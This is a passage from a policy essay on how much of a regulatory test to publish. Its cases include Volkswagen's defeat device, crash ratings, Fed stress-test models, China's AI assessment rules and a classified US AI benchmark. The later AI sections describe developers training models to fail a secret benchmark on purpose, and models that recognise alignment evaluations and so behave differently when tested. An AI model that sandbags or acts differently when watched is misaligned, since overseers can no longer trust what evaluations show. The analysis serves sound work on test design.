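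Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating, and warned against generalising from three cars. But California's regulator, which had provided the dynamometer, pursued the discrepancy. On September 18, 2015, sixteen months after the report, the EPA issued Volkswagen a notice of violation. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reports that the company admitted installing the software in nearly half a million cars in the United States. Yacobucci adds that routine tests of cars in use had missed it, and that the EPA tested only a few dozen vehicles a year. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion penalty (Department of Justice, *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions*).

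If the EPA had kept the test's pattern of speeds secret, the software's time and distance check would have been useless, but the software could still have detected the test because the steering wheel was not moving. If the EPA had also kept the limit secret, the West Virginia team could not have known that its measurements were too high. Because the limit was public, the team was able to expose the fraud with three cars and a small grant.

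### How the regulators responded

A week after the notice of violation, the EPA sent all manufacturers a letter, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*. In it, Bunker (2015) told them to expect extra tests for defeat devices alongside the standard ones. The extra tests could use any driving patterns and conditions that a car might reasonably meet in normal use, but he did not describe the tests themselves. The EPA did not change the emission limits, and it needed no new rule because an existing regulation already allowed such tests.

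California sent a similar warning the same day and began testing immediately. By November 2 it had found evidence of a defeat device in Volkswagen's larger, 3.0-litre diesel engines, which the original notice had not covered. CARB (2015) estimated that about 1,600 vehicles in the state might be affected. Regulators had certified those engines using the published test, and they found the problem less than six weeks after they began varying that test.

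In Europe the problem extended well beyond Volkswagen. The British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models in realistic driving. About 90% exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit that they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the limit, according to the University of Michigan. Many manufacturers openly claimed an exemption in European law that allowed a car to reduce its pollution controls when this was necessary to protect the engine. A varied test would have revealed the high emissions, but a clearer rule was needed to settle whether the exemption covered them.

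Before the scandal, a European Commission working group was already preparing to add on-road emissions tests to type approval (ICCT 2014). These tests became compulsory for new models in September 2017. A technician attaches portable instruments to the car and drives it on public roads for 90 to 120 minutes, covering roughly equal distances in town, in the country and on motorways. The regulation sets permitted ranges for temperature, altitude and driving style, but traffic, weather and route make every trip different.

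The portable instruments used in road tests are less accurate than a laboratory, and manufacturers wanted time to adapt, so the EU at first let new diesel models emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. It later reduced this allowance to about 1.5 times. A tester who varies the conditions has to accept some variation in the results, and manufacturers will press for the largest allowance they can get.

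### Stronger on the side that gets tested

Volkswagen's cheating was a crime, but companies can also game public tests legally. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, crashes new cars and publishes ratings that help sell them. In 2012 it introduced a test in which a quarter of the car's front end, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. Many cars did badly at first, and manufacturers soon strengthened their designs.

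In 2016 the institute ran the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that it had rated "good", its top rating, for the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned the same rating for the passenger's side. The Toyota RAV4 did worst and would have rated "poor". The barrier pushed its structure 13 inches further into the passenger's space than it had into the driver's.

The test had still made the driver's side safer. The mistake was to assume that manufacturers would treat both sides alike when only one affected the rating. The institute began rating passenger-side protection in 2017. It could instead have announced that it would crash one side of each model, chosen by coin toss. Manufacturers would then have had a reason to strengthen both sides, and the institute would have needed only one crash per model.

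### Public limits with unpredictable conditions

Volkswagen and the SUV makers relied on knowing the test conditions. A regulator can vary those conditions and still publish the limit. A manufacturer that knows only the limit on nitrogen oxides has to build a car that emits less to pass. If it also knows the exact speeds, temperature and steering wheel position, it can build a car that emits less only under those conditions.

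American law seems to leave room for this approach, despite the two Chrysler rulings. Peck required a test to give identical results when somebody exactly duplicates its conditions. An agency could choose the conditions on the day and still meet that definition, as long as it recorded them well enough for the manufacturer to repeat the test. Edwards wrote that NHTSA could have required seat belt tests with the block in a range of positions if the standard had included the range or at least referred to it. The company would then have known that its anchorages had to hold anywhere in the range, but not which position the laboratory would pick.

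The range of possible test conditions therefore has to be public, even if the regulator's choice within it is secret. The range also has to be reasonable, because a regulator that could choose any conditions could make almost any car fail, and could use that power against a company it disliked. The EPA's extra tests are defensible because they stay within normal driving, and a car that pollutes heavily on an ordinary road has a real fault.

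This approach works less well when measurements are noisy or a regulator can afford only a few tests. A car might pass on one route and fail on another because of a headwind. Regulators can repeat the test or allow a margin, but both make the result less decisive.

### Cybersecurity, where the attacker reads the rules too

Hackers can learn from a security standard, a risk that emissions standards don't carry. UN Regulation 155, which the EU, the UK, Japan and other countries apply, makes cybersecurity part of type approval. The EU has required it for new models since July 2022 and for all new cars since July 2024.

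The regulation first requires an authority to certify the manufacturer's system for managing security risks, with a new certificate at least every three years. The manufacturer must then assess the risks to each model, protect it against them and test the protections. The regulation contains no list of attacks that a car must survive. The authority or its technical service checks the paperwork and tests a sample of the protections on a real vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks. After approval, the manufacturer must keep watching for attacks and report what it finds at least once a year.

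A public annex lists threats and protections in general terms. One threat is that someone will tamper with the messages a car receives. The details of a particular car's defences stay private. The manufacturer gives the authority a formal set of documents and may keep more sensitive material on its own premises, as long as inspectors can see it. National authorities must also use a secure database, closed to the public, to share their methods and criteria for judging manufacturers.

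This is more secretive than anything in the Chrysler cases. Outsiders know what the manufacturer has to do, but not exactly how much protection an authority considers enough. The rules still led Porsche to stop selling the petrol Macan in the EU in 2024, because redesigning an old model to comply would have cost too much. But the judgment depends so heavily on the assessor that one country's authority could be more lenient than another's without buyers being able to tell.

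The United States has no equivalent standard, only voluntary guidance from NHTSA. A rule like Regulation 155 would be hard to reconcile with the Safety Act, since no instrument can measure whether a company's security precautions are appropriate. The government can still treat a security weakness as a safety defect. In 2015 two researchers took control of a moving Jeep over the internet, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles to fix the weakness. NHTSA did not need a published hacking test to treat the weakness as a defect, but the recall came only after the vulnerable cars were on the road.

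### Automated driving

A detailed public test can also become impossible to run when the product changes. One American standard requires electronic stability control, which helps drivers avoid skidding. In the official test, a machine turns the steering wheel in a precise pattern. Google asked NHTSA how this would apply to a car with no steering wheel. NHTSA replied in 2016 that a manufacturer could not certify a car unless the agency had some way to verify that it complied, so such a car would need an exemption or a new test.

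The agency reversed this position in its 2020 notice because it had come to think that its reply to Google misread the Safety Act. Until then, some companies had kept certifying vehicles that NHTSA could not test exactly as its procedures described, while others had felt unable to. The new reading is fairer to unusual designs, since a carmaker doesn't have to install a steering wheel only so that a test machine can turn it. However, it also weakens the check on self-certification, because the agency can no longer rely on buying the car and repeating the published test.

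Changing the tests doesn't show how well the car drives, and at the start of 2026 the United States had no federal standard for that. NHTSA required companies to report certain crashes, could investigate defects and could grant limited exemptions from standards written for human drivers. It had also announced plans to amend some of those standards. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill before the House of Representatives in early 2026, would require developers to prepare a safety case, an organised argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough.

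Other American vehicle rules are also becoming dated. In comments on outdated standards, MEMA (2026), a trade association of vehicle suppliers, asked for updates to the electric vehicle rule to reflect modern lithium-ion batteries. Agencies have to revise tests more often when they specify them more exactly.

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, goes further. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's continuous attention, originally at up to 60 km/h and, after a later amendment, up to 130 km/h. The regulation describes the situations a technical service must test, such as another car cutting in, but the service chooses the specific speeds and distances and must record them so that others can repeat the test. The requirements for passing are public and apply to any combination of speeds and distances the system is designed to handle, so a manufacturer gains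 little by preparing for one particular manoeuvre.

Motorway lanes are simple enough for that to work. A self-driving car in a city will meet more situations than anyone can list, and regulators can test only a small fraction of them. A UN working party agreed a draft regulation for such systems in January 2026 and put it forward for adoption in June. The draft combines tests on tracks and public roads with an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, a safety case, and monitoring once the cars are in use. Assessors would therefore have to judge whether the manufacturer's safety case is convincing. The Sixth Circuit refused to allow this kind of subjective decision about a crash dummy's neck.

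## Deciding which parts of a test to publish

After the Volkswagen scandal, car regulators kept publishing the emission limits but stopped telling manufacturers every condition of the test. Other products may need a different split between published and secret parts. To find it, a designer can consider each of the five parts of a test and work out what a maker or an attacker could do only if they knew that part.

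### What readers could do with each part

If a regulator publishes its limit on stopping distance, carmakers can meet it by fitting better brakes, which is what the regulator wanted, and attackers learn nothing useful. Publishing the tasks in an AI hacking benchmark would help attackers, as well as developers that only wanted a better score.

| Part | What a maker could do with it | What an attacker could do with it | Usual answer |
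|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Design the product to meet it | Learn in general terms what worries the government | Publish |
| Threshold | Aim to land just on the right side of it | Little, unless the number reveals secret intelligence | Publish |
| Test method | Check its own product, or build one that recognises the test | Learn what kinds of attack the testers try | Publish the range of conditions, but not the choice within it |
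| Test items | Rehearse them | Copy any working attacks | Withhold while in use |
| Results | Advertise a pass, or study a rival's weaknesses | Pick out a product with a known weakness | Publish once the maker has had time to fix the weakness |

These are starting points, and the details of a product can overturn any of them. How long the danger lasts also matters. A driving route is safe to publish as soon as examiners stop using it, whereas a working attack stays dangerous until people have repaired the software it exploits. A government can release the riskier parts in stages, since it can publish withheld material later but can't take back what it has published. This doesn't justify withholding everything, because errors in a secret test last longer when no outsider can find them.

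### When to hide what the tester will check

Part of the case for hiding test items comes from economics. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, explains it with the example of police who can watch only a few miles of a long road. If the police hide, drivers face a small risk of a fine wherever they speed, which is a weak deterrent over the whole road. If the police announce where they are, the deterrent is strong on those miles, so drivers slow down there and speed on the rest.

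The better choice depends on how much drivers gain from speeding. If a small risk of being caught is enough to slow them down, the police should hide. Otherwise, the police do better to announce which few miles they are watching, so that drivers at least slow down there. Lazear applied this to schools. Schools should tell pupils who find learning hard exactly what the exam will cover, because the chance of being asked about anything won't make them study everything. More able pupils learn more if the requirements are less specific.

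The same reasoning applies to a product with 10 hazards when the tester can check only 3. Suppose the maker pays 20 for each checked hazard it has not fixed.

Suppose a technology has 10 hazards and the tester checks three. Fixing a hazard costs the maker 5, and leaving it unfixed costs 20 if the tester checks it. If the tester hides its choice, each hazard has a 3 in 10 chance of being checked, so leaving it unfixed costs 6 on average and the maker fixes all 10. If the tester announces its choice, the maker fixes only those three.

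Now suppose fixing a hazard costs 8. With hidden checks, the maker fixes nothing, because the average penalty for leaving a hazard unfixed is only 6. With announced checks, it still fixes 3 hazards, because fixing each one costs less than the penalty of 20.

In general, suppose there are *n* hazards and *m* checks, the penalty is *F*, and a fix costs *c*. Hiding the checks works when *c* is less than *mF/n*, and announcing them is better when *c* is between *mF/n* and *F*. If *c* is greater than *F*, the maker will pay the penalty whatever the tester does.

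As a middle option, the tester can publish a list of hazards and secretly draw the three checks from it. If the list has seven hazards, leaving one unfixed costs the maker an average of 3 × 20 ÷ 7, about 8.6. That is just enough to get a maker with a fixing cost of 8 to fix all seven.

| Cost of fixing one hazard | Fixed if the tester hides its 3 checks | Fixed if it announces them | Fixed if it draws them from a published list of 7 |
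|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 8 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When full secrecy fails, raising the penalty may work better than announcing the exact checks. If the penalty were 27 instead of 20, a maker facing hidden checks would pay 8.1 on average for each hazard it left unfixed, so it would fix all 10 even if each fix cost 8.

### What the example assumes

The maker in this example knows the ten hazards, how many the tester will check and how large the penalty is, but not which hazards the tester will choose. Drivers in Lazear's example likewise know the speed limit. If the maker knew of only six hazards, it could fix at most six, however large the penalty. The argument therefore supports keeping test items secret only if the standard is public.

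The penalty also has to increase with each failed check. Many approval regimes impose one loss, a refusal, whether the product fails one check or three. Suppose a refusal costs the maker 20 and fixing a hazard costs 5. Under a hidden test, the maker would fix nothing, because fixing all ten hazards would cost 50. It would still fix three announced hazards, because that costs only 15. With a single penalty, hiding the checks works only if a refusal costs the maker more than 50. A refusal may well cost that much for a drug or a frontier model, but a voluntary review with no stated consequences may impose a much smaller loss.

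The example also assumes that the hazards are equally serious. If one could kill thousands of people, a real tester would announce a check on it if that were the only way to get it fixed. Another assumption is that the maker can't guess the checks, but they become easier to guess each time the tester repeats them. The example also assumes that the maker can pass only by fixing the hazard. If the maker can fake a fix for 1, as Volkswagen in effect did, announcing three checks will lead it to fake three fixes without repairing anything.

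The example doesn't include attackers. If a tester announces that it will check three defences out of ten, a burglar will try the other seven. This makes hiding parts of a security test more attractive than the numbers above suggest.

### Why the Federal Reserve hid its models

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, runs a test that fits awkwardly into the five parts. Each year it estimates how much large banks would lose in an imaginary recession. In the 2026 test, unemployment rises to 10% and house prices fall by about 30% (Federal Reserve, 2026). The Fed applies its own statistical models to each bank's loans and investments to estimate how far the bank's capital would fall. Capital is mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to.

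Since 2020, the Fed has used the result to set the capital buffer a bank must hold. The buffer equals the drop in the bank's capital ratio during the imaginary recession plus a year of planned dividends. If the ratio would fall from 12% to 9% and the dividends equal another 0.5%, the buffer is 3.5%. A bank that dips into its buffer faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

For years the Fed published the recession scenario and each bank's results, but not the full models. This worked because the test used each bank's accounts from December 31, and the Fed usually announced the scenario by mid-February, when banks could no longer change what they had owned in December.

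The models were different, because a bank could use them all year. In the Federal Register (2019), the Fed explained that banks with the full models could alter their business to get better results without reducing their risks. If the models underestimated losses on one type of loan, for example, every bank would have a reason to buy more of it, and many banks would then hold those loans when the losses came. Banks might also copy the Fed's models instead of developing their own, creating what the Fed called a "model monoculture", in which they all overlook the same danger.

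The Fed nevertheless published lists of the main variables, along with estimated losses on made-up loan portfolios, so a bank could learn roughly how the models treated a type of lending without getting the formula. The Fed also made a practice of telling banks nothing about the test that it didn't tell the public, and it refused when some banks asked privately for extra details. In August 2026, by contrast, the White House briefed invited companies on an AI framework that it kept from everyone else.

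The Fed's experience with publishing results is encouraging. Before the first test in 2009, many analysts warned that announcing individual banks' possible losses would be destabilising. According to the Fed, publishing them increased confidence instead.

### A stress test that published everything

An earlier American stress test gave the Fed reason to worry. A smaller agency, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), had tested Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies at the centre of the American mortgage market. The law required OFHEO to disclose the model in full, and it published every scenario, equation and parameter.

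Both companies passed comfortably in each of the 24 quarters the test was in force. In September 2008 the government took control of them, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury. Frame, Gerardi and Willen, in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, ran later mortgage data through the published model and found that actual defaults in the crisis were four to five times what it predicted.

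OFHEO had estimated the model from mortgages issued between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it, although lending practices had changed greatly. Frame and colleagues re-estimated it every quarter and added variables such as credit scores. Their version would have revealed a shortage of capital a year before the collapse. The scenario was also too mild. It had house prices rising for the first ten quarters before falling by 11%, whereas actual prices fell by 18%.

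This case is weak evidence that the two companies gamed the test, though people who opposed publishing the Fed's models cited it. Its main lesson is that publishing a model in full could plausibly discourage an agency from updating it. Frame and colleagues suggest that one potential reason OFHEO left its model alone is that changing a fully published rule was cumbersome, although an agency could also neglect a secret model.

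### The banks' lawsuit

On December 23, 2024, the Fed announced that it would propose publishing its models for comment. Banking and business groups sued it the next day. They welcomed the announcement but said a legal deadline in February left them no time to see whether the Fed would keep its word.

The Bank Policy Institute (2024) and the other groups argued in their complaint that the models were binding rules because they determined how much capital a bank must hold. They said the Fed therefore had to publish the models and take comments. The groups also relied on fair notice, the principle on which the government lost the 1998 Chrysler case over seat belts.

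In response to the worry about gaming, they argued that if a bank could improve its result without becoming safer, the model had a flaw, which outside experts could help fix if they could see it. Meanwhile, the Fed's supervisors could deal with any bank that exploited the flaw.

Publishing a model helps correct the flaws that someone reports, but a bank has reason to report only the errors that raise its capital requirement, not those that lower it. A statistical model of a whole economy will always contain both kinds. If the model is published, the errors that raise requirements will probably be corrected faster, so requirements could drift downwards even if every correction is right.

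The complaint also said that banks held excess capital to guard against unpredictable results, which left them less to lend. Fed governor Michael Barr, the main opponent of publication, described the extra capital as a benefit because it helps a bank survive a real crisis. Both sides agreed that secrecy made banks more cautious than the rules required, as Lazear's reasoning would predict, but they disagreed about whether the added caution justified the reduced lending.

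No court has settled the legal question. The groups asked for a judgment in March 2025, but in May they and the Fed jointly asked the judge to pause the case while the Fed wrote new rules, and the judge agreed, Banking Dive reported. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Bank Policy Institute v. Federal Reserve* page lists the case as pending.

### What the Fed decided to publish

The Fed made its proposal in October 2025. Under the plan described in *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, a staff memo by Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025), the Fed would publish each model's equations, variables, coefficients and known limitations, along with the alternatives the staff had considered. It would also take comments on the scenarios every year, and on any material change to a model before the change takes effect. A change would count as material if it could move one bank's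 projected capital ratio by 0.2 percentage points, or the average bank's by 0.1.

The memo acknowledged that publication could lead banks to use similar models and could delay changes to the test while risks built up. It weighed these drawbacks against greater confidence in the test's fairness, free criticism from academics and analysts, and better planning by banks. It also proposed taking the snapshot of each bank's accounts on September 30 instead of December 31. The draft scenarios would be published around October 15, so banks would still see them too late to rearrange their accounts for that year's test.

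Barr voted against the proposal. In his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the models underestimated, and would temporarily buy protection that would improve their test results but be hard to maintain in a real crisis. New limits on scenario design would make the Fed's scenarios easier to anticipate. He complained that the Fed expected more gaming but had not tried to estimate how much this would reduce capital.

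He also objected that the Fed had published the complete models together with the proposal to publish them. If commenters had shown that disclosure was a mistake, the Fed could not have reversed it until the models had changed substantially. This seems the hardest of his points to answer, because the Fed could have sought comments on disclosure before it released any part of the models.

In February 2026 the Fed voted to leave banks' buffers unchanged until 2027 so that it could correct the models in light of the comments. Barr dissented again, arguing in his *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026) that the stagnation he had warned about was already happening, since banks would be holding buffers based on out-of-date risks. A one-year delay during a change of system doesn't prove that the models will stagnate permanently, though supporters of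 publication might have hoped to avoid a delay so soon.

The Fed adopted the final rules, which largely follow the proposal, by six votes to one on September 30, 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). From 2028 it will also average each bank's results over two years. It expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article by 鲍 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that the Fed will test banks with large trading businesses against two different market shocks and count the worse one. The article also quotes Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the think tank Better Markets, who thinks stress tests are an increasingly hollow exercise and that the Fed should stop basing capital requirements on them and use them as a flexible way to find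 weaknesses.

It is too early to know how much banks will game the published models, but the case shows a problem with sorting the parts of a test by name. The Fed's models belong to its test method, and a method is usually fairly safe to publish. But these models are formulas, so anyone who has them and the scenario can calculate a bank's result and search for the portfolio that gets the best result for the most risk. Knowing a crash test's method gives a carmaker no such shortcut, because it still has to build the car. A designer should therefore check whether a part lets the maker compute its result in advance, and treat any part that does as cautiously as test items.

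### How AI test questions leak

Publishing an AI test's questions can spoil the test even if nobody means to cheat. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web. When researchers post a benchmark there, other people copy it into code repositories, quote it in papers and discuss the answers on forums. A model trained on these pages may reproduce a memorized answer that it appears to have worked out.

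Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI measured the effect of leakage in 2024 by writing about a thousand new school arithmetic problems to match a well-known public set. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. The strongest models showed little or no drop, so leakage doesn't always explain a high score.

Developers can remove exact copies of test questions from their training data, and some researchers put a unique string of characters in their benchmarks to make the copies easy to find. Filters are much worse at catching paraphrases and translations. In 2023 Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a fairly small model on reworded test questions, and it matched GPT-4, then the leading model, on the original benchmarks.

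Secret questions can leak as well. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer could record every question. An examiner can require the developer to delete the questions, or can run the model on government machines, but then the developer must hand over the model's weights. Either way, the examiner needs a supply of new questions.

A developer may also want a low score on the classified American benchmark, since a high one would make its model a covered frontier model. If it knew the tasks, it could train the model to fail them while keeping the ability to do similar ones. Tillipman expects developers to game a benchmark almost immediately if the government reveals its prompts, attack methods or detailed scoring rules. This is reasonable to expect when a test influences when a company can launch its main product.

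### Models that suspect a test

A model can infer that it may be being tested even if the questions are secret. This inference sometimes appears in recent models' outputs during alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for instance when it has an opportunity to break a rule.

If a model detects signs of a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use, although it may have behaved the same way anyway. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise a test, but a language model may learn to recognise one from its training data without anyone intending it.

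This problem affects tests of skill less than tests of behaviour. A model can't fake the ability to break into a network, though it could hide that ability.

Publishing complete transcripts of past tests would show later models what tests look like, if developers trained on them. The examiner can instead publish the rates and a general description, and show the transcripts to a limited number of outside researchers. Secrecy alone won't stop models from recognizing tests, so the examiner also has to make tests resemble ordinary use and compare the results with how the model behaves after release.

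### China's published pass rates

China publishes more detailed criteria for AI models than the United States does. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. A national standards committee published the technical requirements in 2024, and the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 replaced them in November 2025.

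The requirements list 31 risks. Seventeen of them concern content that violates "core socialist values" or is discriminatory, and the others include commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. The regime is thus largely a form of censorship, and it says little about whether a model can help someone break into a power station. Its structure is still useful to study, because the company has to write its own test items to a public specification:

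- a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, from which assessors draw at least 1,000 at random, and the model must answer at least 90% acceptably;
- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, with a refusal rate of at least 95% on a sample of 300 or more;
- at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse, with a refusal rate of no more than 5% on a sample of the same size.

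The last two requirements work well together. A company could make its model refuse every question about politics and do very well on the second test, but it would then fail the third.

Because a company that writes its own questions can write easy ones, the authorities also test the model with unpublished questions of their own. In July 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that officials had visited an AI company's office to conduct their audit. The company failed its first attempt without learning clearly why, asked other companies for advice, and passed on its second attempt months later. The authorities publish a list of registered services, which included 302 by the end of 2024, but they don't publish why others failed.

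On paper, China has published the standard, the threshold and the method, and kept back only its own test items and some of the results, much as Britain does with its driving test. But the company in the *Financial Times* report still had to guess. Knowing that the pass mark is 90% helps a developer little if it can't tell which answers an official will accept, and on political subjects that can change with the news.

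### Can the standard be public if the items are secret?

Tillipman accepts that the American government should keep its test set confidential, but she objects to extending that secrecy to the standard, the decision that a model is covered, and any real means of challenging that decision. She wants enough information made public for developers, competitors, federal buyers, Congress and the courts to understand what covered status means. CAISI, the civilian testing office, would publish a common method and outside assessors would apply it, while the NSA would supply details of the threats in a confidential annex.

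She insists on this because federal purchasing could turn the voluntary test into a requirement. Openness was also declining when she wrote. She cites a *Wall Street Journal* report, published a week after Trump signed the order, that officials had told CAISI to stop reporting publicly on its assessments while the government put the order into effect.

Her opponents could use the Fed's experience to make a strong reply. A standard precise enough to design to may reveal part of the test. If the government announced that a model is covered once it can take over a particular make of industrial controller, it would tell attackers which controllers to look at. If it published too much, it could not take the information back. Publication could also slow the government down. The Fed took 21 months to go from its first announcement to final rules, and companies release new AI models every few weeks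 or months.

The reply needs some other way to keep the testers honest, and a policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) proposes one. The memo points out that the NSA helps set the benchmark and also decides alone which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It would keep the benchmark classified but have federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, run the tests. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and AI developers don't fund them. A centre would report whether a model exceeds the threshold, or that the result is undetermined, and the NSA's director would still make the decision. The memo suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year.

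This would improve on the present arrangement, particularly for catching technical errors. But the Defense Department sponsors these centres, so they are more independent of the developers than of the government. A classified report also can't reassure a competitor who suspects favouritism, or help a developer plan its next model. The memo also calls for the government to publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access, so it seems to favour some limits on secrecy.

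The reply's strongest point is about precision, but it applies only to some ways of writing a standard. The government could describe the skill and leave out the target, for example by covering any model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. The UK's AI Security Institute described its simulated network in roughly those terms without giving attackers anything to use. A score on the secret benchmark, such as "12 tasks out of 20", would be harmless to publish but a poor substitute, because a developer that had never seen the tasks couldn't interpret it.

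A standard written this way should also be less likely to go out of date. The Fed has to take comments on material changes to its models because it uses them to calculate a binding requirement. A sentence about breaking into company networks would need revising far less often, and the testers could replace every secret task they use to test for that ability without changing the sentence.

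## Making the criteria by notice and comment when part is secret

If an American agency wanted its rules to cover any AI model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help, it would have to define "well defended" and decide how much human help is too much. Agencies usually settle such questions by notice and comment, under section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The procedure depends on the agency telling the public what it proposes and why, which is awkward if the reasons include classified attacks. But nuclear and aviation regulators have used it for security standards with secret parts.

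### The ordinary procedure

The Act itself asks for a notice, a chance to comment and a short explanation. Courts and presidents have added most of the rest.

1. The agency drafts the rule. If the rule is significant, a White House office reviews the draft, which can take up to 90 days, according to Mark and Scher.
2. The agency publishes the proposal in the Federal Register and cites its legal authority.
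3. It discloses the studies and data behind the proposal so that outsiders can dispute them. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many cases against agencies, has required this since 1973. In 2008 it ruled against the Federal Communications Commission for releasing staff studies with passages blacked out.
4. Anyone can comment. Agencies usually allow 30 to 60 days, and sometimes 180 for a complicated rule.
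5. The agency answers the significant comments and revises the rule. The White House can then take another 90 days to review it.
6. The agency publishes the final rule with its reasons. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later.

The U.S. Code's *Rule making* (2023) section lets an agency skip publishing a proposed rule if it names and notifies everyone subject to it. This might appeal to an AI regulator, since there are perhaps five to ten American firms at the frontier and notifying them would take an afternoon. But a firm that reached the frontier a year later would have had no warning, and outsiders might never learn of the proposal in time to comment.

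### When an agency can skip it

Congress can exempt an agency from notice and comment, but a later statute overrides section 553 only if it does so expressly, as the Congressional Research Service (2016) explains. Section 553 also has its own exemptions, including one for government contracts, so the section would not require comment on a purchasing rule that favoured tested AI models, although a separate procurement law often would.

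Another exemption covers military and foreign affairs functions, and it is the obvious one for a benchmark built by the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. Mark and Scher think an AI licensing scheme could foreseeably qualify. That seems doubtful for the whole scheme, since telling a company when it may sell a product to the public bears little resemblance to a military function. Courts have also read the foreign affairs part narrowly, and some have asked agencies to show that public rulemaking would have had clearly undesirable international consequences. The exemption applies only "to the extent" that such a function is involved, so an agency could claim it for a rule's classified annex and still take comments on the main text.

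In 1973, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedure, proposed writing that distinction into law. The change would have limited the exemption to matters that an executive order specifically requires officials to keep secret. The proposal drew on Bonfield's *Military and Foreign Affairs Function Rule-Making Under the APA*, which sought to balance public participation with efficient government. Congress left the broad wording in place. ACUS also pointed out that agencies can still take comments on exempt rules, and urged them to do so where appropriate.

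An agency can also skip comment for "good cause" if taking comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, but it must give its reasons in the rule. The Federal Aviation Administration's *High Density Traffic Airports; Slot Allocation and Transfer Methods* (1992) is a routine example. Congress had just passed a bill postponing a rule on takeoff and landing slots, and the agency changed the date at once because airlines needed to know about the change.

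Good cause can also cover more serious matters. Mark and Scher cite a 2003 rule that let aviation officials take away pilots' certificates on security grounds. The D.C. Circuit accepted that waiting for comments would have been too dangerous, even though the rule came more than a year after the September 11 attacks. But courts read this exemption narrowly. A regulator could probably use it if a new model turned out to have an ability nobody had planned for, but would struggle to use it for a routine update.

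### The airport body scanners

The remaining exemptions cover procedural rules, interpretive rules and general statements of policy. The government invoked all three in an airport security case and lost on each.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began using body scanners in 2007, at first only for selected passengers who had already walked through a metal detector. The machines produced a crude image of the passenger without clothes. In May 2009 more than 30 organisations asked for a 90-day public rulemaking. The TSA replied to their other concerns but ignored that request, and early in 2010 it decided to use the scanners everywhere as the main check. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), one of the organisations, sued.

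In the D.C. Circuit's *Electronic Privacy Information, et al v. DHS, et al* (2011), Judge Ginsburg took the three exemptions in turn:

- A procedural rule governs how people deal with an agency and does not change their rights. The TSA argued that passengers had always had to pass through a checkpoint. Ginsburg found this too abstract, because a scanner intrudes on privacy in a way that a metal detector does not, and few regulatory procedures affect so many people so directly.
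- An interpretive rule explains what existing law means. The TSA relied on a statute telling it to develop and deploy new detection technology, and on its own regulation telling passengers to comply with screening. Ginsburg replied that an agency could avoid comment altogether if it could write a broad regulation and then "interpret" it into specific duties.
- A general statement of policy describes an agency's plans without binding anyone. The FDA's guidance to drug companies is non-binding in the same sense. Courts look at whether the wording is mandatory and whether the agency applies it as if it were. Ginsburg called it absurd to suggest that passengers were not bound by the choices they met at the checkpoint.

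The TSA therefore had to take comments on its decision to make scanners the main check. The court did not order it to publish its secret standard operating procedures. EPIC's privacy and constitutional claims failed, so the TSA lost only on procedural grounds.

The court let the scanners stay in use, because cancelling the rule would have disrupted airport security, and told the TSA to act promptly. It left open whether the agency could claim good cause. An agency has little reason to hurry when it can keep its rule while it fixes the procedure, and the TSA took 20 months to publish a proposal. It still had no final rule in July 2015, when petitioners including the Rutherford Institute, a civil-liberties group, asked the court to intervene. The TSA issued the final rule in March 2016.

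The 2026 AI framework would probably qualify as a policy statement if companies could really decline to take part. But its title would not be decisive under the D.C. Circuit's test. If officials began to treat a refusal as grounds for restricting a model, developers could reasonably argue that the framework was binding and that the government should have taken comments first.

### The exemption in export law

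The Commerce Department did not have to follow section 553's notice-and-comment procedures when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the department's export-control work from that section and, except in penalty cases, from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers under the statute or violated the Constitution, but it can't use the ordinary complaint that an agency acted without good reasons. Commerce must notify two congressional committees before it amends its export regulations.

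The same Act does require notice and comment when the government identifies "emerging and foundational technologies" that need controls. Commerce may then impose interim controls on those technologies, including by private letter. Commerce reportedly relied on that power for the Anthropic letter, so a company could ask when the government had identified frontier models through the required process, a question no court has answered.

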